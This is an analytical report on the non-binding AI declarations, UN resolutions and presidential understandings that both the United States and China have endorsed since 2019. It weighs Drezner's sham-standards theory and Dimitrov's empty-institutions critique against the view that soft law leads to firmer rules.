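# Non-binding AI agreements endorsed by both the United States and China

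## The agreements and what "non-binding" means

On 21 February 2026 the United States and China endorsed the same declaration on artificial intelligence (AI) at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The summit was the fourth in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). It instead referred to several voluntary initiatives, including one to pool research capabilities across borders.

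The two governments have both endorsed about eight non-binding texts on AI since 2019, depending on how one counts those that exist only as separate announcements. They include principles from the Group of Twenty (G20, the forum of large economies), summit declarations, United Nations resolutions and short pledges between the two presidents. None of them creates a legal duty for either country to do anything about AI. The endorsements still attract attention because a rule on advanced AI that left out either country would miss much of the technology. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

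Observers disagree about how much these agreements are worth. Some think governments issue them to satisfy audiences at home and abroad, then carry on as before. Others see them as an easy first step in a process that can lead to binding rules. Both sides agree that the texts are non-binding, but less follows from that than it might seem.

### Treaties, declarations, resolutions and readouts

An agreement between states is binding if the states intend it to be, and its title matters little. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes what follows from that intention. Each party must perform the agreement in good faith, even where its domestic law conflicts with it. A party that breaks the agreement is legally responsible, whether or not it meant to break it. The injured state can then demand that the other restore what it took or, failing that, pay compensation.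 If the offender refuses, the injured state may retaliate within limits, for instance by withdrawing a trade concession of equal value. Because there is no world police force, the injured state does most of the enforcing.

A treaty also changes how governments argue. Once a rule is law, a government that wants to escape it has to argue from the rule's text, purpose and permitted exceptions, and cannot just appeal to its own interests.

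Treaties are usually signed, ratified (a state formally consents to be bound, usually after approval at home), given a date of entry into force, and registered with the United Nations. Where these features are missing or ambiguous, lawyers look at the context. Abbott and colleagues point out that the working presumption is that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. That presumption helps to explain why AI agreements repeatedly stress that they are voluntary. The New Delhi text, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages to rule out a binding interpretation.

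A political declaration is a text in which states set out shared aims or principles and indicate that they accept no legal duty. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and human rights between the Western and Soviet blocs. Its parties specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. A state that ignores such a declaration faces no legal claim, but others may still criticize it, cite its own words against it, or impose political consequences.

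A summit statement has the same legal status but is produced differently. The host government usually drafts it, with the closing ceremony as the deadline, and then collects endorsements. Sometimes the host cannot get agreement and instead issues a chair's statement, which represents only the host's position.

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, can only make recommendations to states on matters such as AI, although its resolutions look more like legislation, with numbers and numbered paragraphs. It has more authority within the UN, where it controls the budget and can create new bodies. Its August 2025 resolution setting up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI therefore immediately required the UN to run both, but it did not oblige the United States or China to heed the panel's findings.

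The weakest form is the readout, a government's own published account of a meeting, whose wording the other side has not agreed to. For example, ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both governments' versions of what came out of Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue" with an exchange "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but the term does not appear in the Chinese version.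 This discrepancy is trivial, but a similar one over a word like "weapon" or "incident" would not be.

A readout does not necessarily record an agreement. American and Chinese officials held their first government-level talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and both sides published readouts afterwards. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* judged from public information that the talks had produced no major substantive agreement.

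"Non-binding" describes the legal consequences of breaching a text, not how demanding its commitments are. Binding agreements can be weak. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The 1994 climate convention requires action on emissions, but only after each government has considered its own national priorities. Abbott and colleagues note that a declaration could in principle have exactly the same content as a treaty.

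### Signing, endorsing, co-sponsoring, joining a consensus

Journalists often write that a country "signed" an AI declaration, but signing has a technical meaning for treaties. Someone with authority to commit the state signs the treaty, and ratification normally follows. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The signature already has some force while the state decides whether to ratify, because a state that has signed should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose during that time.

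A government endorses a declaration by telling the host that it may list the country's name, and no parliamentary vote is needed. A country can endorse after the summit has ended, as Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala did with the New Delhi declaration, and can later drop the commitment without formal notice. The Indian government accurately headed its list "Endorsing countries/international organizations", though the press called the endorsers signatories.

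States can show support in two further ways in the General Assembly. A state can co-sponsor a draft resolution, which names it as a backer before adoption. Joining a consensus takes much less. The presiding officer asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the Assembly adopts the text without a vote. A delegation that dislikes the resolution but does not want to be seen opposing it can stay silent, then take the floor to distance itself from particular paragraphs. Consensus therefore shows little more than that no state openly objected. Headlines that "all 193 members" supported a resolution are usually based on this procedure.

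### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Binding" and "non-binding" are crude categories, so scholars of international relations often use three scales instead. Abbott and colleagues proposed them to describe how legalised an arrangement is. Driving is an everyday example of all three.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule binds as law. A posted speed limit scores high. A handwritten sign from parents asking drivers to slow down near a school scores low, even if it names the same speed, because ignoring it breaks no law.

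Precision is the extent to which a rule leaves no doubt about what it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise and "do not drive recklessly" is not. (The pair comes from the article itself.)

Delegation is the extent to which the parties have given someone else the power to interpret and apply the rule. A traffic court, for example, decides whether a driver broke the speed limit, even if the driver thinks that 70 was safe on an empty road.

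For AI declarations, the most important interaction among the scales is between vagueness and delegation. Domestic law can use a standard as loose as "recklessly" because courts define it case by case. Such courts are rare between states. Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors who interpret a vague international norm are most often those whose conduct it is meant to govern. If two governments promise to make AI "trustworthy" and no one else has the authority to define the term, each will probably decide that its own systems already qualify.

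Otherwise, states can mix the three as they like. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all of them. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act was moderately precise but not binding. The broad middle ground, where a commitment is weak on at least one scale, is usually called "soft law".

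The New Delhi Declaration ranks low on all three. It describes itself as voluntary, uses general language, and has no outside body to apply it. The article's classification would group it with arrangements such as the Group of Seven. The 2025 UN resolution is a little different because it involves a modest amount of delegation to a standing scientific panel, though the panel is advisory and has far less authority than a court.

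### Which texts each power endorsed

The table lists the main texts by date. Three are General Assembly resolutions, whose titles appear in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The United States led resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China led resolution 78/311, on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and equipment for AI. Resolution 79/325, from 2025, set the terms of the panel and the dialogue.

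| Date | Text | Washington | Beijing | How they gave assent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Yes | Yes | All G20 leaders welcomed the principles in a joint declaration at Osaka |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Names on the host's list |
| March 2024 | General Assembly resolution 78/265 | Yes, as lead sponsor | Yes, at least by joining the consensus | No vote |
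| May 2024 | Seoul summit: leaders' declaration and ministerial statement | Yes, both | No, neither | Names on the hosts' lists |
| July 2024 | General Assembly resolution 78/311 | Yes, at least by joining the consensus | Yes, as lead sponsor | No vote |
| November 2024 | Lima pledge on human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Separate readouts |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | No | Yes | Names on the host's list |
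| August 2025 | General Assembly resolution 79/325 (panel and dialogue) | Not clear: no objection that forced a vote | Yes, and welcomed it publicly | No vote |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | Names on the host's list |
| September 2026 | Washington understandings on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Yes | Yes | Separate published texts |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on human control | Yes, by a minister's account | In part | Separate accounts, no joint text |

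New Delhi is the best documented of these entries, because the list that India's Ministry of External Affairs published names every endorser, with China at number 15 and the United States at number 89. News reports disagree about the total because it has grown. On 21 February 2026 it was 88, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) recorded that three more countries had joined by 24 February. The ministry's list later reached 92: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the declaration in the same week, so endorsing it probably committed them to little.

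*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, calls the Bletchley Declaration the first major international declaration on AI safety endorsed by both the United States and China. The United States refused to sign the statement in Paris, as Daily Sabah noted when the country rejoined the list of signatories a year later.

The 2025 resolution is hard to classify as a joint endorsement. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called it "a significant step forward in global AI governance". On the American side, the adoption shows only that the United States did not force a vote. That is weak evidence of endorsement, so a count of joint US-China texts should exclude the resolution or mark it as doubtful.

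The record of the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is even thinner. The American account comes from a television interview the next day, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to a Russian-language report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, Xi said the two countries should prevent AI risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control (*Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь*, 2026). Xi's statement is broader than Bessent's because it covers all AI, not just military AI, but it describes what Xi urged rather than what both men agreed. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes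 that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

Repetition can also inflate the count. The two governments had already agreed in May to hold the dialogue they "established" in September, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Even with these caveats, the table shows that each country has declined a text the other accepted, China in Seoul and the United States in Paris. So neither government endorses these texts automatically, and each sometimes refuses one even though it requires no signature, imposes no duties and is largely unspecific.

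### What would count as an effect

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of the three scales so that researchers could ask separately whether agreements that rank higher on them lead to more compliance.

They also give an example of how much a rule's effect can differ from what its form suggests. Suppose drivers on a road normally go 50 miles per hour. A legal limit of 55 is binding and exact, but it doesn't change how they drive. A sign reading "drive slowly" is vague, but if drivers take it to mean ten below their usual speed, they slow to 40. Political scientists use "depth" to mean the difference between what states do under an agreement and what they would have done without it. States can easily comply perfectly with a shallow agreement, so checking whether the United States and China behave consistently with an AI declaration isn't enough to test its effect. Their behavior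 has to be compared with what they would have done without the declaration, which nobody observes directly.

A declaration might also have no depth when it is adopted and still matter later, by making a harder agreement easier to reach. "Hardening" is the move from a non-binding text to one that is more precise, monitored or binding. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational and not very precise, but the later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights turned much of the same material into binding obligations, with modest institutions to implement them. Abbott and colleagues suggest that a declaration can lead to hardening because it shapes, over time, what governments do and expect of one another, and because a government that has accepted a principle is in a weaker position to object when somebody proposes to build on it.

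The ozone treaties, another common example, fit less well because even the first was binding. They did harden quickly, from a vague convention in 1985 to the detailed Montreal Protocol in 1987. Hardening also doesn't happen everywhere. The level of legalisation stayed roughly constant in the whaling regime, and it fell in monetary affairs when governments gave up fixed exchange rates. The article takes no position on whether the general trend is upward. Even when a hard text follows a soft one, this doesn't show that the soft one helped, since the same change in interests could have produced both.

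The question for each text in the table is whether it changed what either power does or made a later, firmer agreement more likely.

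## The case that such texts are empty, or worse

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner set out a theory that explains why governments would issue an agreement that changes nothing. The book is about how countries come to share rules, or fail to, on matters like food, banking and the internet. AI was not among his cases, but the theory deals with a situation much like the present one, in which a few powers could set rules for everyone else if they wanted the same rules.

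### Market size and the bargaining over rules

Drezner (2022), in *Why Global Platform Governance is a Sham*, uses "great powers" to mean jurisdictions with very large markets. A company that sells worldwide would rather design a product once than redesign it for every country, so it tends to follow the rules of its biggest market and sell the same product elsewhere. The rules of large markets therefore spread even where no government forces them on another. Drezner accordingly divides governments into rule-makers and rule-takers.

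If one market dominates, the rules its government prefers usually spread, whether they are strict (the "Brussels effect", after the seat of the European Union) or lax (the "Delaware effect", after the American state whose company law attracts corporations). If several markets are large, their governments have to bargain. In 2007 Drezner counted two, the United States and the European Union. Each had a market of over $10 trillion, and together they took 41% of the world's imports, according to Bach's review of Drezner's book, *Winter 2007 (21.4) Review* (2007). By 2022 Drezner had added China, and he concluded that no economic arrangement could be truly global without China's agreement.

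Political scientists often describe this bargaining with a game called the "battle of the sexes". A couple wants to take a holiday together, but one prefers the beach and the other the mountains. Both would rather go to the less-liked place together than go alone, so they disagree only about where to go. Regulators are in a similar position when a common rule would make trade easier. Each wants the common rule to be close to its own, so each has a reason to legislate first and present the others with a finished rule. If several do that, they may end up with no common rule.

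Drezner's most important change to this game is to drop the assumption that a common rule is always better than none. Changing a rule uses up money and political support, and he calls this the adjustment cost. In his example, travellers would benefit if every country used the same kind of electrical socket, but countries built their grids long before so many people travelled, and changing them would cost far more than buying the occasional adapter.

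Summarising the book in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Drezner argues that adjustment costs are highest where the people affected can't get out. An investor who dislikes a new rule can move money abroad, but a farmer can't move a field and so lobbies and votes instead. He therefore expects countries to have the most trouble agreeing on rules about land, labour and consumer products. Globalization increases the benefits of common rules but does little to lower these costs.

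Great powers have what Drezner calls a bargaining core when some common rule would leave each of them better off than having no rule. Bach quotes the central claim of Drezner's book, that a core is "a necessary and sufficient condition for effective global governance". This implies that summits cannot produce effective rules without a core, and that great powers that have one will get their rules even if most other countries object.

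### Four outcomes

Whether a core exists depends on how far the great powers disagree. The outcome also depends on whether other countries are willing to follow them. The Internet Governance Project's *Drezner Muffs Internet Governance* (2007), a critical review of Drezner's book, sets out the four combinations of these two factors.

| | Other countries follow the great powers | Other countries' interests diverge widely |
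|---|---|---|
| Great powers agree | Harmonized standards (the technical running of the internet) | Club standards (rules against money laundering) |
| Great powers disagree | Rival standards (genetically modified crops) | Sham standards (what people may publish online) |

Finance is Drezner's main example of a club. After the financial crises of the 1990s, the United States and the European Union both wanted stricter financial rules, but these were expensive for banks in developing countries to meet. So the two powers worked mainly through a small body, the Financial Stability Forum, and less through larger institutions that decide by consensus. The Group of Seven had used the same method against money laundering. It set up a task force, wrote the standards, and coaxed or pressed smaller jurisdictions to comply.

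No set of rules on genetically modified crops was acceptable to both the United States and Europe. American rules were permissive and European rules strict, and the farmers, biotechnology companies and consumers affected could not avoid them by going elsewhere. Each government promoted its own standard in whichever international body was friendlier to it. Other countries split between the two standards, and neither power persuaded the other.

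Sham standards appear when the great powers disagree and neither has a loyal bloc behind it. The powers may still issue a global text, but nobody can enforce it. In Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), the law professor Kal Raustiala describes such standards as "so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect".

Drezner cites Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which covers free expression, as one example of a sham. The declaration later led to a binding covenant, so the example is not clear-cut. Article 19 can still be a sham, though, because governments that wanted to censor the internet kept doing so, and China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

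The Internet Governance Project review estimates that the theory works 75–80% of the time but says that it fails on the internet itself. European governments favoured different protocols from the ones that now run the internet, and the American government was divided, so the theory should have predicted rival standards. Instead, researchers and companies adopted the better technology and everyone else followed. When the United States and Europe later disagreed over who should oversee internet addresses, Europe did not build a second system, probably because splitting the internet would have cost too much. Bach adds that Drezner had only a few cases, from a period of twenty or thirty years.

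### Why governments that disagree still agree on a text

When the great powers can't agree on a rule, they often issue a declaration anyway, because voters, companies, allies and smaller countries want to see governments deal with the problem, and a declaration is an easy way to show that they are. Bach describes sham standards as vague texts that might satisfy various political constituencies while doing nothing as regulation. Refusing to join can also look bad, especially if most of the world has agreed.

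Governments may join negotiations they oppose to avoid openly refusing, as happened with the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A coalition of non-aligned countries, including Sweden, Mexico and Yugoslavia, wanted to ban weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union did not, but they took part for over a decade rather than openly block a humanitarian project. The resulting treaty is legally binding but has no system of verification or enforcement, so this kind of weakness isn't confined to voluntary texts.

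A small numerical example makes the logic clearer. The example is this report's own, not Drezner's. Two powers, P and Q, regulate the same thing, and points on a line represent the possible rules. P's rule is at 0 and Q's is at D, so D measures how far apart they start. Each gains B if they adopt a common rule, and each loses 1 for every unit it has to move. If they settle on a rule at point x between them:

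- P gains B − x
- Q gains B − (D − x)

P won't accept a rule above B, and Q won't accept one below D − B. The bargaining core is the range from D − B up to B, which is empty if D is more than twice B.

Suppose B is 4. If D is 6, any rule between 2 and 4 suits both powers. A rule at 3 gives each a gain of 1. P prefers a rule at 2, where it gains 2 and Q gains nothing, and Q prefers one at 4, so they haggle as the couple did over the holiday.

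If D is 10, P won't go above 4 and Q won't go below 6. If they split the difference at 5, each gives up 5 for a benefit of 4. Compensation doesn't help either, because their net gains add up to 2B − D, which is now −2 wherever they put the rule, so neither power can gain enough to compensate the other.

Now suppose the two powers can endorse a vague text. By endorsing it, each power gains 1 with its audiences and loses 0.2, mostly through diplomats' time and the risk of awkward questions later. Each is 0.8 better off, so both endorse it, and their rules stay at 0 and 10.

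The text would also be worth 0.8 to each power if D were 6, and they might endorse it on the way to a real rule. So an observer who sees only a vague text can't tell whether the powers are too far apart to agree on a real rule or have just started talking. The example suggests that critics are mistaken when they treat the vagueness of AI declarations as proof that nothing firmer is possible.

The example also can't explain refusals. If endorsing were always worth 0.8, nobody would ever decline, yet China didn't endorse the Seoul texts and the United States didn't endorse the Paris one. Either endorsing those texts had greater drawbacks than it seemed to, or some audience that mattered disliked them. The theory can accommodate this, but only with separate evidence about who the audiences were. Without that evidence, it explains neither endorsements nor refusals, because it would fit both equally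 well.

### What the theory predicts for AI

Drezner's writing comes closest to AI in a 2022 essay on whether countries could agree on how online platforms like Facebook should moderate content. He expected "sham governance", in which countries would sign a few token global agreements with no enforcement and do the real regulation nationally.

His first reason is a difference in values. The American constitution protects many kinds of speech that other countries restrict, while China's definition of harmful content includes "smearing national heroes and martyrs". He also thinks the companies make agreement harder. The big platforms can afford long political fights, and they pay far better than governments, so they hire the people who understand the technology. Regulators then have to negotiate with firms that know much more about it. Much of this applies to AI, which involves the same two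 powers and some of the same companies.

If AI is a sham case, then four things should be true of the agreements on it:

- **Vague wording.** Precise terms would expose the disagreement between the powers.
- **Wide membership.** A text that costs almost nothing to endorse has no reason to exclude anyone, and a long list of names impresses the audiences it is meant for.
- **No monitoring.** Powers that don't plan to move have no use for an inspector.
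- **National rules.** Each power goes on regulating AI as it would have done anyway.

The New Delhi Declaration fits the first three. But people who see such texts as first steps would expect the same, because an opening text has to be easy to accept. The best test is therefore national rules and whether the texts get firmer over time. If Drezner is right, later declarations should be no more demanding than early ones unless the powers' interests have changed.

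Drezner would probably also expect many overlapping agreements. In *Regime Proliferation and World Politics* (2007), he argues that when several sets of rules cover the same subject, a government that breaks one can say it is following another, which makes violations hard to prove. All governments can choose the forum that suits them, but powerful ones do it better because they can create new bodies and punish those who don't cooperate. The AI texts already come from several forums, including the G20, the summits and the General Assembly.

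Drezner doesn't claim that great powers ignore all rules. In late 2003 the Bush administration lifted its tariffs on imported steel after the World Trade Organization ruled against them, even though removing them hurt the president politically before an election. The steel case had a definite rule and an outside body to apply it. An AI declaration has neither, so the fact that governments sometimes obey trade rulings is little reason to expect them to follow it.

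### Sham standards or rival standards

Under Drezner's theory, great powers that disagree can also each write real rules and get a group of countries to adopt them, as happened with genetically modified crops. The United States and China could do the same with AI.

He considered this possibility for online platforms. The number of authoritarian governments had grown, and they might have followed China while the richer democracies followed the United States. He thought it unlikely because neither power had dependable followers. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the extent of American surveillance, including of allies, had left those allies less trusting. China's aggressive diplomacy had made even authoritarian leaders wary of giving it too much control.

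The existing texts show few signs of two blocs, since rivals have endorsed the same ones. This is weak evidence, because endorsing a text requires so little of a country. A better indication would be whose rules other countries copy into their own laws and whose systems they allow. The European Union is a great power by Drezner's measure and passed its own binding AI law in 2024, so there could be three sets of rival standards rather than two.

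AI may also be too broad to count as one case. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on using private regulators to make AI safer, discusses von Ingersleben-Seip's finding that countries had successfully adopted international technical standards for AI but not ethical ones. Von Ingersleben-Seip attributed the failure to large differences in values. Similarly, engineers agreed on common internet protocols while governments still disagreed about what people could say online.

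The summit declarations are mostly about principles, so they fall on the difficult side of that divide. "Sham standard" therefore seems the better description of them, if Drezner's theory applies to them at all. Rival standards could still develop in national laws, because governments writing competing rules can all endorse the same statement of values.

### A market theory and a security technology

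Drezner's theory is about commerce, and some of the most important questions about AI are about weapons. Market size gives a government power over companies that want to sell there, but not over another country's army. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little with each other in 1963, yet they agreed on the test ban treaty that year, so the size of the Soviet consumer market doesn't explain the treaty.

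Market size may also be a poor measure of which powers matter. The European Union has a very large market, but the United States and China together hold most of the world's AI computing infrastructure. European rules could greatly affect the AI products that companies sell to the public but have very little effect on what the US and Chinese governments build for themselves.

Cheating is a bigger problem in security than in many technical standards. Once the couple has agreed on the beach, neither gains by secretly driving to the mountains. Similarly, a company that abandons a common standard loses its customers. But a government that promised to limit a weapon and secretly kept building it might gain an advantage. An effective agreement would then require a way for each side to check on the other, as well as a bargaining core, so Drezner's theory is too optimistic about security. It may fit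 civilian AI better. According to *Both eyes open*, von Ingersleben-Seip's data suggest that countries want different ethical standards, not that they are leaving others to do the work.

In other respects the theory may be too pessimistic. Avoiding an accidental war is worth far more than selling the same product in two countries, so B could be very large. The adjustment cost could also be close to zero, if neither government wanted to do what both are giving up. Such a pledge would not be a sham in Drezner's sense, because the powers really would agree, but it might still change very little. Anyone who dismisses an AI pledge should therefore say whether the two governments disagree about what it means or already agreed before they made it, because these are different complaints.

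AI is also a young industry. Drezner expects the strongest resistance in mature sectors, where many people have built their livelihoods around the existing rules. In 2019, when both powers endorsed the G20 principles, neither had many AI rules to give up, so moving to a common standard might have been fairly easy. It has probably become harder since, as companies have spent heavily on data centres and governments have come to see AI as a matter of national strength. If so, waiting makes agreement harder. Drezner's 2022 essay similarly describes platform companies that became harder to regulate as they grew.

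The theory's simplest claim, that governments won't adopt a common rule if they would lose more than they gain from it, carries over best. The parts about companies and market access apply to commercial AI but barely to military uses.

### Empty institutions and the forest forum

In Drezner's theory, a sham standard is useless but mostly harmless. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov goes further, arguing that governments sometimes set up institutions designed to do nothing, and that these "empty institutions" then make real policy harder to achieve.

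Dimitrov's main example is forests. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a forest treaty and issued a non-binding statement of principles instead. Further talks during the 1990s also failed to produce a policy agreement. According to *Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov 2005), governments then created the United Nations Forum on Forests, a body "deliberately deprived of decision-making powers", rather than abandon the deadlocked talks.

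The forum held its organizational session in February 2001 and was still meeting in May 2026. At its fifth session, in May 2005, it agreed on four global goals, which included reversing the loss of forest cover and reversing the decline in aid for managing forests sustainably. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026) records that countries also agreed in principle to negotiate, at some future date, the terms of reference for a voluntary code or international understanding. So after four years they had not begun to negotiate what even a voluntary code should cover.

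Walking away would have been easier for governments than attending meetings for 25 years. Dimitrov attributes their decision to stay to a norm, widely accepted among governments, that countries should deal with environmental problems together. The norm was strong enough to keep them talking but not to make them agree on a policy. This is close to Drezner's explanation, in which governments want to satisfy their audiences, but it gives more weight to what governments think is expected of them. It also means that Dimitrov's own case isn't one of pure cynicism, since governments that cared only about their interests could have left.

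Dimitrov thinks that empty institutions do harm in two ways. They hide the failure of negotiations, since the public sees a new institution and assumes there has been progress. They also give states an excuse to say "We don't need anything else", as he put it in Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021). He gave the forest forum and the 2009 Copenhagen Accord on climate change as examples.

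Copenhagen is a less convincing example than forests. The accord was a weak, non-binding text that governments put together after failing to agree on a treaty. But it called for national pledges on emissions, and the 2015 Paris Agreement, which is a treaty, is built around national pledges too. The Paris pledges are still not binding, so Dimitrov could answer that Paris is fairly empty as well. Even so, the accord didn't stop governments from negotiating something more formal six years later.

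*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a similar complaint about AI. It argues that everyone claims to support "responsible AI", but governments believe they are in an arms race and so make sure that concrete constraints are "deferred, diluted, or displaced". One of its examples is the Group of Seven's Hiroshima Process, in which reports on the risks of advanced models are voluntary so that no country has to hold back its own industry. It dismisses another text, saying that the only firm commitment in it was to meet again.

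This describes the texts well, but it doesn't show that they do harm. In the article's account, rivalry makes governments weaken their domestic rules and also makes them cautious abroad. The empty declaration and the missing regulation then have the same cause, so getting rid of the declaration wouldn't bring the regulation back. Dimitrov's charge holds only if governments or the public would have pushed harder for real rules without the declaration.

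### Whether there was a treaty to displace

The numerical example shows how a vague text might do this. In the earlier case where D is 6, any rule between 2 and 4 would have suited both powers. Suppose that 1 of the 4 units each would gain from a common rule is credit from its audiences. If the powers endorse a vague text first, they already have that credit, so a real rule would add only 3. P won't go above 3 and Q won't go below 3, so the core shrinks to a single point at which neither gains anything more. Even the slightest effort of further negotiation would be enough to stop them. Each is left with 0.8 from the vague text, when a real rule at 3 would have given each 1.

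If D is 10, no rule was achievable, so the vague text displaces nothing. This is the usual reply to Dimitrov's charge, and the forest case supports it to some extent. Treaty talks had failed repeatedly before the forum existed, so the forum can't have caused those failures. Drezner accepts that some problems are like this, writing in Cato Unbound's *Thickening Global Government* (2007) that adjustment costs can be so high that not cooperating is the best outcome for everyone involved.

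The reply is stronger in the case of the United States and China, because none of the texts that both have endorsed replaced a draft AI treaty between them. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it, but China had taken no part in the negotiations. It's hard to see how a declaration at Bletchley or New Delhi could have prevented a treaty that neither country had proposed to the other.

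Critics of the AI summits sometimes argue both that declarations are empty because the United States and China are too far apart to agree on a real rule, and that the declarations displace such a rule. These two criticisms don't fit together very well. Declarations between powers that far apart waste time but displace nothing. They might have displaced a real rule if one was within reach, but then the distance between the powers can't be the reason the declarations are empty.

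The best way to combine them is to recognize that interests change. Ann Florini, a governance scholar who responded to Drezner in Cato Unbound, objected that he treats a state's interest as fixed and clear, when in practice many groups fight over what it should be. Two powers with no core today might gain one after a serious accident or a successful campaign. In the example, B would have to rise from 4 to above 5 for a rule to be worth having when D is 10. A declaration could prevent that rise if it calmed people just as the pressure was building.

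Florini and Drezner disagreed about how much a campaign over AIDS medicines achieved. In the late 1990s, campaigners tried to stop drug companies from using patent rules to keep these medicines expensive in poor countries. In 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization issued the Doha Declaration, which said that patent rules should leave room for public health. Drezner argues that the campaign's success was short-lived, because the United States and the European Union then narrowed the exception and the United States signed trade deals with stricter patent rules. Florini replies that the campaign had a large effect on the companies. They dropped a lawsuit against South Africa, Glaxo gave a South African manufacturer the rights to its AIDS medicines, and Merck cut its prices in many developing countries.

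Drezner is probably right about the governments and Florini about the companies. But the companies made these concessions before the trade ministers adopted the declaration in November 2001, so they aren't evidence of whether the declaration defused the pressure. The later narrowing of the exception is consistent with Dimitrov's charge, though the two governments might have tried to narrow it anyway. AIDS campaigners were also well organised and had a specific demand, whereas "trustworthy AI" gives campaigners much less to hold anyone to. A vague text on AI may therefore defuse pressure more easily than a declaration on medicines could.

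Direct evidence of displacement would be a government turning down a binding proposal because a declaration already covers the subject. This is most likely to happen with autonomous weapons, since UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to conclude a binding treaty on them by 2026. The American version of the Shenzhen understanding on human control covers some of the same issues. If the United States or China cites that understanding as a reason not to negotiate a treaty, Dimitrov's charge will apply to AI much as it does to forests.

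## The case that such texts are early building blocks

Defenders of non-binding agreements mostly accept that the texts do little by themselves. They argue that governments start with weak texts because firm ones are slow and risky to negotiate, and that a weak text can make a firmer one easier to reach. Governments do have good reasons to start with weak texts, but it is much less certain that these lead to firmer ones. The scholar best known for explaining why states choose informal agreements thought most do not.

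### Why governments choose informal agreements

The standard explanation comes from a 1991 article by the political scientist Charles Lipson, reprinted in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg, 2006). Lipson doubts that even treaties bind states the way contracts bind companies, because no court can make a government comply. In his account, a government that ratifies a treaty publicly stakes its reputation, and if it breaks the treaty, others will trust it less. An informal agreement puts less reputation at risk, so it is easier to enter but less reliable.

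Informal agreements are attractive partly because they can be quicker to reach than treaties. Negotiators took eight years over the 1963 test ban treaty and seven over SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons that never won the Senate's consent. Informal agreements also avoid ratification, can be kept out of public view, and are easy to revise. The oil-exporting countries in OPEC set their production quotas informally, even though their economies depend on the quotas, because they need to change them whenever the oil market changes.

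Ease of revision explains the AI declarations better than secrecy, which can't be the reason because governments publish them in order to be seen. Lipson points out that the superpowers could use treaties for nuclear weapons because missiles take years to build, so each side could predict how a limit would affect it. Even then, negotiators usually confined the treaties to existing types of weapon and gave them expiry dates. AI models change within months, and a government that accepts a fixed limit today can't tell which country the limit will favour in three years. But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, since governments could also handle it with short treaties or exit clauses.

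Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal developed the idea that non-binding texts can be a step toward binding ones in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). Binding rules are hard to negotiate because each government checks every phrase for something it might regret. They also reduce a government's control over its own decisions, which Abbott and Snidal call a sovereignty cost. Both problems are especially serious when nobody knows how the issue being regulated will develop. A softer text lets governments start cooperating and see how an arrangement works before deciding whether to commit to it. Abbott and Snidal also think soft law can be the best permanent arrangement, so in their theory a text that never becomes binding hasn't necessarily failed.

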